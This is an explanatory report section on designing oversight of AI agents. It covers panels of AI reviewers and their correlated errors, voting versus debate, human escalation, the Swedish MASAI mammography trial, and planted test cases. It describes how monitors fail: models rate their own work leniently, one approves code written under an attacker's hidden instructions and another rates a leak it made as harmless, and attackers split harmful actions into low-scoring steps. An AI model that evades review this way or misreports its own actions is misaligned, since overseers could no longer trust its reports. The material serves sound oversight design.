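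Independence is the assumption that usually fails. Suppose the three 80% reviewers share a single judgement in half of all cases, perhaps because a command looks equally harmless to all of them, and judge independently in the other half. The majority is then right 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 89.6% = 84.8% of the time, which is half the improvement over a single reviewer that full independence would give. Adding more reviewers can't raise accuracy above 90%, because the group is still right only 80% of the time in the shared half.

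### How many reviewers should it take to block an action?

Majority vote is one of several possible rules for combining the reviewers' decisions. The table applies three rules to the usual 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous. It assumes that each reviewer catches 80% of dangerous actions, wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, and makes errors independently of the others. It also assumes that a person spends two minutes checking each blocked action.

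| Who has to object | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Blocked actions | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer, working alone | 80% | 5% | about 508 | 17 hours |
| Any one of three | 99.2% | 14.3% | about 1,435 | 48 hours |
| At least two of three | 89.6% | 0.7% | about 81 | nearly 3 hours |
| All three | 51.2% | 0.01% | about 6 | 13 minutes |

Letting any one reviewer block suits irreversible actions, where a miss does far more harm than an unnecessary question. Applying that rule to every action would give the people who check the blocks too many to handle. If 200 of the 10,000 actions are irreversible, applying it only to those raises about 29 false alarms, which take an hour to check. A majority vote is a better default for actions that someone can undo. Requiring all three reviewers to object makes sense when the response would be disruptive, such as shutting down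 an agent that runs a customer's website, but it misses half of the dangerous actions, so something else has to catch those.

If the reviewers share their judgement half the time, the rules produce more similar results. The catch rate falls from 99.2% to 89.6% when any one reviewer can block, and the false alarm rate rises from 0.7% to 2.9% when a majority decides.

The choice also depends on which mistakes the reviewers tend to make. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compares one AI judge's safety verdicts on agents' responses with a person's. On 855 responses by agents that could draw on stored memories, the judge missed 2 unsafe ones and raised 112 false alarms. Giving more judges like this one a veto would mostly add false alarms, while requiring a majority to flag a response could remove some. A veto is better suited to reviewers that usually err by missing problems.

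### Models often fail on the same cases

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another, each with more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong on the first leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but more accurate models also agreed more often even when they came from different companies, which is a problem for anyone who wants to build a panel from the best models available.

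Random guessing is a weak baseline, since some wrong answers would seem plausible to anyone. Errors in the answer key can also make models appear to fail the same question. Such errors may explain some of the 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models got wrong in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024).

Still, shared errors can cancel the benefit of a vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voted on legal questions. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option and outvoted those that were right.

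A reviewer of agent actions only decides between allowing and blocking, so two reviewers that are both wrong always agree. What matters is how often they are wrong about the same action. Researchers measure this with the average correlation between pairs of reviewers' errors, ρ, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. For n reviewers, a standard formula from survey statistics converts it into an equivalent number of independent ones:

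effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven companies. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. With an average correlation of 0.39, the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

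The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while a simulation of independent judges with the same individual error rates predicted about 94%. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of that gap. People disagree about many of these items, so some of the panel's "errors" may be reasonable readings. But on RewardBench, a test with clearer answers in which a judge picks the better of two responses, the panel was right 92.7% of the time and its best member 95.5%.

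Comparing a panel with its best judge is a demanding test, because an organisation would have to know which judge is best. The nine models were right 67.5% of the time on average, so an organisation that picked one at random would have gained an average of 4.5 percentage points by using all nine instead. An earlier study favoured panels, and Kohli explains the different result by noting that the study compared them with the average judge.

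Newer models are more accurate, but their errors overlap even more. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench. Each model was right about 92% of the time. A majority vote of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 98% of the time, but the majority vote of these three was right 93.3% of the time. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and the correlation of 0.56 between their errors made them equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

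These leading models' errors were much less correlated with those of smaller models that anyone can download, at only 0.07. A panel of six leading and five smaller models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, compared with 1.9 for the six alone. The mixed panel's majority vote scored 91.5% on RewardBench, below the best three, because the smaller models were often wrong. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the mixed panel scored 71.3% and the best three 68.0%, a difference of ten pairs. OpenAI also mixes models, checking its internal coding agents' runs with several monitors, including older ones.

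### Reviewing work by the same model or company

Many systems use the same model to act and to review. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues had ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate the risk or correctness of code and computer actions. The models rated the work either in a new conversation or in the one where they had just produced it.

Models were more lenient when judging their own work in the same conversation than when judging work in a new one, especially if the work was bad. In a new conversation, a model had a 99% chance of rating a randomly chosen working piece of code above a faulty one. This fell to 89% when the model wrote and rated the code in the same response. In one setting, models became five times as likely to approve code they had written while following an attacker's hidden instructions. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of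 leaking a confidential document as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 after apparently leaking it itself.

Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. The bias came from the conversation's structure, and moving the action to a new conversation largely avoided it. Auto mode and Auto-review use a separate reviewer, which should protect them from most of this effect. A system that asks the agent whether its last step was safe lacks this protection. Its developers may not notice the bias in testing, because a typical test set contains code from other models, and the bias mostly disappeared when models rated such code.

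Reviewing in a new conversation doesn't remove mistakes that models share because of similar training. Kim and colleagues found that when a model grades other models' answers against its own, it overrates weaker models, especially those from its own company, because it accepts wrong answers that match its own.

Choosing a reviewer from another company may help less than expected. In Kohli's main test, errors had a correlation of about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different companies. The three most similar pairs all combined models from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. Hossain and colleagues likewise found similar correlations between leading models from different companies (0.42) and among Google's Gemini models (0.40).

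### Does debate beat a vote?

In a debate, each model answers a question, reads the others' answers and revises its own, usually for several rounds before a final vote. This could let a model correct a mistake before the vote. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested whether debating improves on voting straight away, using five copies of one model and seven sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.

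| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |

With Qwen, voting beats this form of debate overall only because of simple arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and debate 76%. On the other six sets, debate averages 73.4% and voting 73.2%. With Llama, voting still leads by about two points when arithmetic is left out. Longer debates tended to lower the average for both models. Choi and colleagues also tested a larger Qwen model on two sets, and it did about equally well with either method.

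They explain the results with a model in which each debater counts the answers it sees. Suppose a debater starts with a count of 6 for the right answer and 4 for the wrong one, giving it a 60% chance of answering correctly, and its four peers start the same way. Of the five answers it then reads, including its own, an average of three are right and two are wrong. Adding these to its starting counts gives 9 to 6, which is still 60%. A single debate can spread either the right answer or the wrong one, but on average the debaters are no more likely to be right afterwards, a property that makes the process a martingale.

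Choi's theorem no longer applies if debaters can recognise a good argument as well as count answers, because their beliefs then drift towards the truth. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses the theorem alongside one by Hu and colleagues, who proved that debate can beat voting under certain conditions. The two results start from different assumptions, so both can be true. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) argues that training models to debate can create this drift by making their private criticism of the other answers more accurate.

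In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started debates with more varied answers and trained models to state how confident they were and to take the others' confidence into account. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, Qwen's accuracy was 36.1%, compared with 33.5% for a plain vote, and Llama's was 35.2%, compared with 29.0%. On a broad test of general knowledge, the gains were half a percentage point or less.

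The comparison gives debate an advantage, because the debaters had extra training and chose their starting answers from a larger pool. Stated confidence added little on GPQA. Models that Zhu and colleagues trained only to pick the best of the group's answers, starting from the same varied answers, reached 35.3% and 35.0%.

Other results are mixed. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), debate did little better than voting with one small Qwen model but kept a lead with a newer one. *HCP-MAD* (2026) reports 54.0% on GPQA for a system that combines debate with weighted voting, and 52.5% for a simple vote. That is a difference of three questions if the test was the 198-question version, which the percentages fit. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) reports that, in earlier work, debate among copies of one model often failed to beat voting with the same amount of computing.

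Using different models may improve judgment more than having copies of one model talk to each other. In *Multi-agent decision making* (2026), a vote of three different models scored 93.4% on medical questions, while five copies of one of them had scored 91.2% in earlier work. This doesn't prove that variety helped, because the other two models may have been better at medicine.

For reviewing agents, debate has a further drawback. If the reviewers talk until they agree, nobody can see that they disagreed at first.

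### Sending disagreements to a person

That initial disagreement can help decide which cases people see. The system follows the reviewers' verdict when they all agree and sends the case to a person when they split. The three independent reviewers in the table would unanimously block 51.2% of dangerous actions, split on 48% and unanimously allow 0.8%. They would also split on about 14% of harmless actions. People would receive about 1,430 cases in every 10,000 actions, and about five of those cases would be dangerous.

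A majority vote would already block 80% of the dangerous actions on which the three reviewers split, so a person who decides these cases instead must catch at least 80% of them, or the system will miss more. Yan's participants caught about 60% of overreach in a much shorter and less repetitive task.

It is worse when the reviewers are all wrong together, because then nobody sees the case. If they share a judgement half the time, all three allow 10.4% of dangerous actions, compared with 0.8% if they judge independently. An organisation that watched only the split cases would see no sign of these errors.

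In Kohli's main test, the panel was right on 63.1% of the items where the judges disagreed and 90.9% of those where they agreed. Sending the split items to people would have shown them about 250 of the panel's 280 errors, but they would have had to review 681 of the 1,000 items. The judges were unanimous on the other 29 errors. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts would have been wrong, but 9.1% were.

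*Minority Sentinel* (2026) had three models from different companies debate 1,754 questions. The majority was right in 74.3% of them, and the outvoted model in another 10.0%. Even a perfect referee choosing between their answers would be wrong on the remaining 15.7%.

Small panels also give only a coarse signal. *trajectory-judge* (2026) uses a panel of three runs of the same model and treats the share of votes as a measure of confidence. Three yes-or-no votes are either unanimous or split two to one, so that measure can take only two values.

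### What has been tested on agents' actions

The evidence on voting and debate comes almost entirely from questions with known answers or from choices between two pieces of text. None of the studies above measured whether a panel of models catches dangerous agent actions more often than its best member does alone. Khullar and colleagues tested agents' actions and code, but with one reviewer at a time.

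Some findings suggest that reviewers of agents share blind spots too. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025) reports, based on a human check of 100 agent runs, that several AI judges often missed unsafe behaviour that the agent never put into words. For example, an agent might call the tools that carry out an unsafe request without saying that it agrees to it. A vote can't catch a case that all the judges miss. In Anthropic's August study, even people were less likely to catch the commands that the automated reviewer had missed.

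The most direct tests on agent actions combine a model with fixed rules, and the two fail for different reasons. *AgentTrust* describes early tests in which a model checked every action that the rules hadn't blocked, and either the rules or the model could flag an action. Adding the model reduced misses but raised false alarms from 2.3% to 9.0% on the developers' own test set, partly because the model tended to flag commands when it had no information about their setting. In a pilot where the model checked only the actions that the rules had marked as doubtful, the combination kept about 80% of the reduction in misses with about 30% of the added false alarms.

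A later version of *AgentTrust* let the model step in only when it was confident. On 630 separate actions, the miss rate fell from 6.1% with rules alone to 0.9%, while the false alarm rate stayed at 2.1%. On a harder set, mostly attacks whose danger lay in their intent, rules alone were right 48.1% of the time, while four models from two companies each scored 84% to 85%. Scores this close give little reason to expect a large gain from choosing one model over another, though the four may have missed different attacks.

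Rules also miss some kinds of fault. The eight rules in *trajectory-judge* caught every fault of four kinds in agents' runs but none of two other kinds. A rule written afterwards caught all 50 faults of one of the missed kinds, but it also flagged 27 of 47 agent runs that had passed the checks.

Reviewers can also differ in the information they receive. If three models read only the command "python3 setup.py", none of them would have the information in Caper's report on the command's effects, and adding a fourth model with the same input would not supply it.

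## When should several people decide together?

Organisations can combine human reviewers as well as AI ones. A colleague may have information that no model has, such as which customers depend on a server, but each extra human reviewer uses attention that is already scarce.

### Four ways to share 100 cases

Suppose an automated reviewer sends 100 ambiguous cases a day to human reviewers, and 10 of them are dangerous. Each human reviewer needs two minutes per case, catches 60% of the dangerous actions and wrongly refuses 10% of the harmless ones.

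The simplest arrangement is to split the queue, so that one person judges each case. In independent double review, two people judge every case separately, and the team needs a rule for disagreements. One refusal can be enough to block the action, or a third person can decide. It takes less reviewer time to have one person judge every case and ask a colleague only when in doubt. A group can also discuss each case and decide together.

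The table assumes that people err independently. In the row for second opinions, the first reviewer has doubts about 20 of the actions they would approve, including two of the four dangerous ones. A colleague can refuse any of those 20. In the last row, three people spend five minutes on each case.

| Arrangement | Reviewer time a day | Dangerous actions caught | Harmless actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
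| Split queue | 3 h 20 min | 6.0 of 10 | 9 of 90 |
| Second opinion on 20 doubtful cases | 4 h | 7.2 of 10 | about 11 of 90 |
| Double review, one refusal blocks | 6 h 40 min | 8.4 of 10 | about 17 of 90 |
| Double review, a third person settles disagreements | about 7 h 20 min | 6.5 of 10 | about 3 of 90 |
| Joint discussion | 25 h | unknown | unknown |

Second opinions on doubtful cases are worth the time here, catching 1.2 more dangerous actions for 40 minutes' work. But they only help if reviewers are unsure about the cases they would get wrong, and a reviewer who is confident about all four of their misses will never ask about them.

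Bringing in a third person to settle disagreements barely improves the catch rate, because that person often sides with the reviewer who missed the danger. Its main benefit is fewer refusals of harmless actions. As with AI reviewers, letting one refusal block the action is better when a miss would do serious damage.

The cost rule from earlier also applies to a second reviewer. If a harmful action costs $10,000 and each review costs $2, the first reviewer is worth paying for when the chance of harm is above 1 in 3,000. A second reviewer adds only 24 percentage points to the catch rate, so the chance of harm has to be above about 1 in 1,200 to justify paying for one, or higher if wrong refusals are expensive.

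Discussion is hardest to justify with numbers, because nobody has measured how well groups catch dangerous agent actions. It makes most sense when each person knows a different part of the answer. If an agent proposes deleting a database table, an engineer may know that no program uses it, while a lawyer knows that the company has to keep its contents for seven years. Alone, the engineer could reasonably approve the deletion and the lawyer could reasonably refuse it, and counting their votes wouldn't combine what they know. At 15 minutes of staff time per case, a team could discuss five cases a day but not 100.

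### The Swedish mammography trial

The best trial evidence on using risk scores to decide how many people see a case comes from breast cancer screening. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) cites a meta-analysis suggesting that this finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than a single reading. The second reading doubles the number of readings and, in a programme that finds about five cancers per 1,000 women, accounts for roughly one in eleven of the cancers found.

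The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether a second radiologist could read only the riskiest scans. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan without AI. In the other group, an AI system scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists in this group saw the score and, for scans scoring 8 or more, marks on suspicious areas.

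In both groups, radiologists could refer a difficult scan to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided together whether to recall the woman for more tests. The AI group used single review for most scans, double review for the riskiest, and discussion for some of the doubtful ones.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) later reported the interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round or within two years.

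| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists for every scan |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per woman screened, without a significant increase in false positives. Nobody measured the time saved, but it would be about 970 hours at the 50 readings an hour that Lång and colleagues assume.

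Interval cancers matter most for judging whether it was safe to remove the second radiologist, because they include cancers that screening missed. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the result is consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more, so the trial met its goal of showing that AI-supported reading was not much worse. It didn't show that AI-supported reading prevents interval cancers, though ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the lower rate as a reduction the trial found.

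Gommers and colleagues also report that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without. These figures count a cancer as missed only if it appeared as an interval cancer. The rates in the table correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, so most of the improvement comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening. Some of those might never have harmed anyone. The AI group had 23 more in situ cancers, which haven't spread into surrounding tissue and sometimes never do, although about half of the 23 were high-grade.

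The scores were very good at showing where a second reading might matter. Lång and colleagues give the breakdown for the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group:

| AI score | Women | Radiologists per scan | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 72.3 |

About 7% of the women had scans that scored 10, and these scans contained 85% of the cancers found. A radiologist would have to read about 5,000 scans that scored 1 to 7 to find one cancer, compared with 14 scans that scored 10.

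The trial can't show how much of the gain came from this allocation of radiologists. Radiologists in the AI group also had the scores and marks, and the researchers told them to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Any of these could have helped them find more cancers.

### What carries over to agents

The idea of reserving second opinions for the riskiest cases applies easily to agents. But MASAI is much weaker evidence that this is safe for agents, because it had several advantages that most organisations supervising them lack.

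Missed cancers usually come to light eventually, so the researchers could follow the women for two years and count the cancers that screening had missed. But a leaked password may never be traced to the agent that leaked it, so an organisation could remove its second reviewers, see no rise in reported incidents and wrongly conclude that removing them had no effect.

The radiologists were also experienced. Fourteen of the 16 had more than five years in breast imaging, and 12 read at least 5,000 scans a year. Only those with more than two years' experience could read scans alone. The testers and students in experiments on agent approval had no comparable training.

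Mammograms are also much more stable than agent actions. All the scans came from one type of machine, and one version of the AI system scored them. In earlier studies of that version, 87–90% of screen-detected cancers were among scans scoring 10, so the researchers had good reason to assign the second radiologist to those scans. A company that switches to a new agent model may face mistakes its risk scores have never been tested on. An attacker may also break a harmful action into harmless-looking steps to get a low score, a problem that mammogram screening doesn't have.

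Perhaps the most important difference is that a radiologist read every scan in MASAI, however low its score, whereas agents usually carry out low-risk actions with no human review. Among the scans scored 1 to 9, the single radiologist found 36 cancers, or 15% of the total. MASAI therefore supports going from two reviewers to one, but not removing human review altogether.

AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* describes MASAI as the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results. One centre read all the mammograms, so the results may differ at other centres, even for mammography.

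### Two people can make the same mistakes as one

In the table of arrangements, we assumed that a second reviewer judges as carefully as the first and makes different mistakes. An experiment published by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in 2000 gives reason to doubt this.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the experiment in detail. On a simulated flight, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. They kept a symbol on a moving target, watched gauges and responded when their aircraft passed points on a map. An automated aid announced most events and told them what to do, but it failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions six times. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

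On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Working in pairs did not significantly change either number.

A small benefit could have gone unnoticed in groups of this size, but a large one would probably have shown up. If each student in a pair missed about 31% of the unannounced events, independently of the other, both would have missed the same event about 10% of the time, and the pairs would have missed about 0.6 events instead of 1.85.

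In these pairs, though, the pilot made all the responses, while the co-pilot was supposed to help watch for events and also had 75 multiplication problems to solve. This is more like asking a busy colleague to keep an eye on an agent than having two people judge each case independently. The participants were also students, with no real aircraft at stake. A companion study with professional pilots found that the errors persisted in two-person crews, but it had no pilots working alone for comparison.

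In another experiment in Skitka's report, students with an aid missed an average of 2.44 of six events when it failed to announce them, while students without an aid missed an average of 0.18 of the same events. A second person may add little if both people are waiting for the same aid to alert them.

Training did reduce one kind of error. Students taught about automation errors followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training. Telling students that they had to verify each instruction, or adding the word "Verify" to the display, had no significant effect. None of the training reduced the number of missed events.

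People may also try less hard when they share responsibility, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites a 1989 study by Harkins and Szymanski in which people in groups of three thought of only 75% as many uses for an object as when they worked alone. The groups also made more than twice as many errors when watching for brief flashes on a screen. When two people review a case in turn, both may check it less carefully because each relies on the other.

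Other people's presence can also improve performance. Skitka describes a theory that an audience or co-worker strengthens whatever response people already tend to make. If so, having others present would help careful reviewers but could make those who approve by habit do so even more readily. Recording each person's verdict separately may reduce loafing, because each reviewer is then accountable for their own verdict.

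### Answer first, compare afterwards

Reviewers should normally record a verdict before seeing anyone else's. In the earlier example, the first reviewer misses four of the ten dangerous actions. An independent second reviewer catches 60% of those four, bringing the total caught to 8.4. If the second reviewer sees the first verdict and copies it half the time, the total is only 7.2, though the review may take just as long.

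Copying also makes the records misleading, because two approvals look the same whether both people checked the command or one trusted the other. Like debate among AI reviewers, copying hides any initial disagreement.

Breast screening programmes and studies differ in whether readers can see each other's assessments. In MASAI, the second radiologist could see the first one's assessment in both groups, so the trial didn't test whether hiding it would be better. German screening uses two independent readings, followed if necessary by a consensus conference or an arbitrator, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. In ScreenTrustCAD, described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists couldn't see the AI's result, and a scan with a high AI score went to a consensus conference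 even if no radiologist had selected it.

Showing reviewers some information first may help. Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the AI's risk scores, hoping to bias their judgment in a useful direction. People miss rare problems partly because they don't expect them, so knowing that about one in 14 women with a score of 10 has cancer should make a radiologist more willing to report something suspicious. A low score should prevent some false alarms.

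Lång and colleagues took the unchanged false positive rate as a sign that the scores hadn't caused harmful bias, but it only rules out bias towards seeing too much cancer. A radiologist who trusted low scores too much would miss cancers, so the later interval cancer results are more reassuring on this point. Lång and colleagues also warn that people may rely on the AI more over time.

A team can get some of both benefits by asking each reviewer for two verdicts. In MASAI, radiologists read each scan without the AI's marks before looking at it with them. A reviewer of agent actions could likewise record a verdict, then see the risk assessment or a colleague's verdict and decide whether to change their own. The record would show which information changed each reviewer's mind, although a reviewer in a hurry might treat the first verdict as a formality.

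### Giving each case to the right person

When one person judges each case, the team still has to choose who that is. Sending every case to the best available reviewer can waste that person's time.

Suppose an engineer and a lawyer can each take one more case today. The engineer would catch a bad customer email 85% of the time and a bad database deletion 80% of the time. The lawyer would catch the email 80% of the time but the deletion only 30%. If the email arrives first and goes to the engineer, who is better at catching it, the lawyer gets the deletion and the average catch rate is 57.5%. Swapping the cases raises the average to 80%.

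DeCCaF, a workload-limited method from Alves and colleagues, uses a solver to search for swaps like this across a whole batch of cases. If someone is away, the team only has to change that person's limit, without retraining the models that estimate risk and reviewers' accuracy. DeCCaF can also learn from ordinary records in which only one person judged each case, while many earlier methods needed every reviewer's answer to every training case.

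Alves and colleagues tested it on a million synthetic bank account applications, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. A separate model flagged suspicious applications. The researchers set it to flag either 5% or 15% of honest ones. Nine simulated analysts and a machine split the flagged applications roughly equally. The table gives the weighted total of mistakes per 100 flagged cases, counting a missed fraud as 1 and a wrongly rejected customer as 0.057.

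| Who decides the flagged cases | 5% of honest applications flagged | 15% of honest applications flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: reject them all | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| The machine alone | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Analysts and machine, at random | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Whoever seems best and still has time | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| DeCCaF | 3.40 | 3.19 |

When the system flagged more applications, assigning each case to the analyst who seemed best and still had time did no better than assigning cases at random. DeCCaF cut the cost by about 10% compared with either method. Alves and colleagues also tested changing the cost of wrongly rejecting a customer to one fifth or five times its original value. DeCCaF was clearly better than choosing the analyst who seemed best in five of the six resulting scenarios. In the sixth, that comparison was inconclusive and DeCCaF did no better than random assignment, probably because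 the estimates of which analyst would be right were unreliable.

Alves and colleagues used a formula they wrote to generate the analysts' mistakes, and real people may be less predictable. Most of the researchers work at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software. The test forced the analysts and the machine to share the cases, so it measures how well DeCCaF divides the work, but not how many people are needed to do it.

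Learning each person's strengths requires many decisions with known outcomes. Each simulated analyst had about 2,900 past decisions, and in the first column's scenario about 11% involved fraud, or roughly 330 cases. If only one in 1,000 of the agent actions a reviewer saw were dangerous, 2,900 decisions would include about three dangerous actions, far too few to tell whether someone is good at spotting bad deletions but poor at spotting leaks. Teams will probably have to start with simple rules based on people's jobs, such as sending database changes to database engineers.

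A solver also works best when it is given many cases at once, so it suits a daily review of logs better than requests from agents waiting for permission. A team could still allocate waiting requests in batches every few minutes.

Skill-based allocation can also be unfair. If the best reviewer gets the hardest cases, that person's error rate may rise above a weaker colleague's. Alves and colleagues suggest giving everyone some randomly chosen cases to compare reviewers fairly and detect changes in their skills. Hard cases may also be more tiring, which DeCCaF doesn't account for.

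### When the law requires two people

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act will require at least two people to confirm any match made by a remote biometric identification system, such as one that matches faces on a camera to a database. An organisation will not be allowed to act on the match until people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*.

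According to the Act's explanatory text, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, two people are required because a wrong match has serious consequences. They may work for the same organisation or different ones, and one may be the person operating the system.

Article 14(5) requires double review in which one refusal blocks the action. Its requirement for separate verification should rule out one person checking the match while the other just signs. But the article doesn't explicitly forbid the second person from seeing the first one's answer, so two people could follow the procedure and still influence each other.

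A broad exception covers systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum when EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. A wrong match in these settings could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the people with the most to lose may not always get the second check.

Article 14(5) will not apply to this group of high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed it from the original date of 2 August 2026.

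The two-person rule does not extend to AI agents in general, but it is a more reasonable model for the few actions where a mistake would be severe and permanent, such as deleting the only copy of a customer database. Applying it to every agent action would double the number of reviews, and four reviewers who could only just keep up by splitting the queue would fall behind at once.

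## How can an organisation tell whether review is working?

An approval log records who approved which action and when. It doesn't show whether that person read the request, because approving a command after studying it leaves almost the same entry as approving it without looking. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes an extreme case from military targeting, in which officers formally approved every output of an AI system but spent as little as twenty seconds on each, mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic.

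### Measures from ordinary records

Time per decision is most useful for showing when a reviewer can't have read what they approved. At 250 words a minute, a 500-word plan takes two minutes to read, so a reviewer who approves it after five seconds hasn't read it. A slow decision is weaker evidence of care, since the reviewer may have stepped away. Quick decisions aren't always careless, though. Yan's participants took about eight seconds per decision and still blocked about 60% of the overreach.

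*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends comparing how often a reviewer overrides a machine with the machine's measured error rate. Someone who never overrides a machine that makes mistakes isn't really reviewing it. The comparison works well when mistakes are common. If 2% of an agent's actions are wrong, 500 actions contain about ten mistakes, and a reviewer who refuses nothing has missed them all. But if only 0.1% are dangerous, there is a 61% chance that 500 actions include no dangerous ones, and then even a perfect reviewer would refuse nothing. Matching the error rate also isn't enough to show that review is working, because a reviewer who refused 2% of actions at random would catch only about 2% of the mistakes.

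Agreement between reviewers is easy to misread. Two people who each refuse 1% of requests at random will agree on about 98% of them. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, would be about zero. A high kappa is more reassuring, but reviewers can agree because they copy each other or make the same mistakes.

A short review queue may mean that reviewers work efficiently or that they have stopped reading the requests. The average age of open cases leaves out requests that expired before anyone answered, and it can hide a few low-priority cases that have waited for days. A team should therefore also track the age of its oldest open case and the number of requests that expire.

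Counting the harm found later comes closest to measuring what the organisation cares about, but the count depends on how hard people look. A company that hires more investigators may find twice as many incidents as it did the year before, even if its agents caused fewer.

All of these measures become less reliable once managers turn them into targets, a problem known as Goodhart's law. If every decision has to take at least thirty seconds, reviewers can simply leave the request open for thirty seconds.

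### Planted test cases

Airports measure review more directly. Threat image projection, or TIP, occasionally inserts an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the scan of a real passenger's bag. When the screener spots it and presses a button, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. Because the airport knows where every fake threat is, it can calculate what share of them each screener catches.

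Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many tests it takes to tell good screeners from bad ones. They measured this by reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people and not from chance. If a set of tests has reliability r, a set k times as long has reliability:

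k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

About 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. By the formula, 200 tests would raise it to 0.82 and about 390 to 0.9. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining.

An organisation can estimate its team's average catch rate long before it can fairly judge any one reviewer. If each reviewer of agent actions answers 100 requests a day, and 2% of those are planted as tests, a team of 20 would complete 100 tests in two and a half working days. One reviewer would need 50 days.

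Screeners' scores on the planted images are related to how well they detect real threats. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security, and screeners found 79% of the items. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of finding a smuggled item. But screeners caught a larger share of the planted images than of the real items, so a score of 90% doesn't mean a screener would catch 90% of real threats.

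Planted tests may also improve detection by making threats seem less rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which students searched for a T or an O among similar letters. Planted tests raised their catch rate on the other targets from 68% to about 76%, with no significant increase in false alarms. But when every planted target was the same letter, students got no better at finding the other letter. Planting only dangerous deletions may therefore not help reviewers catch more data leaks.

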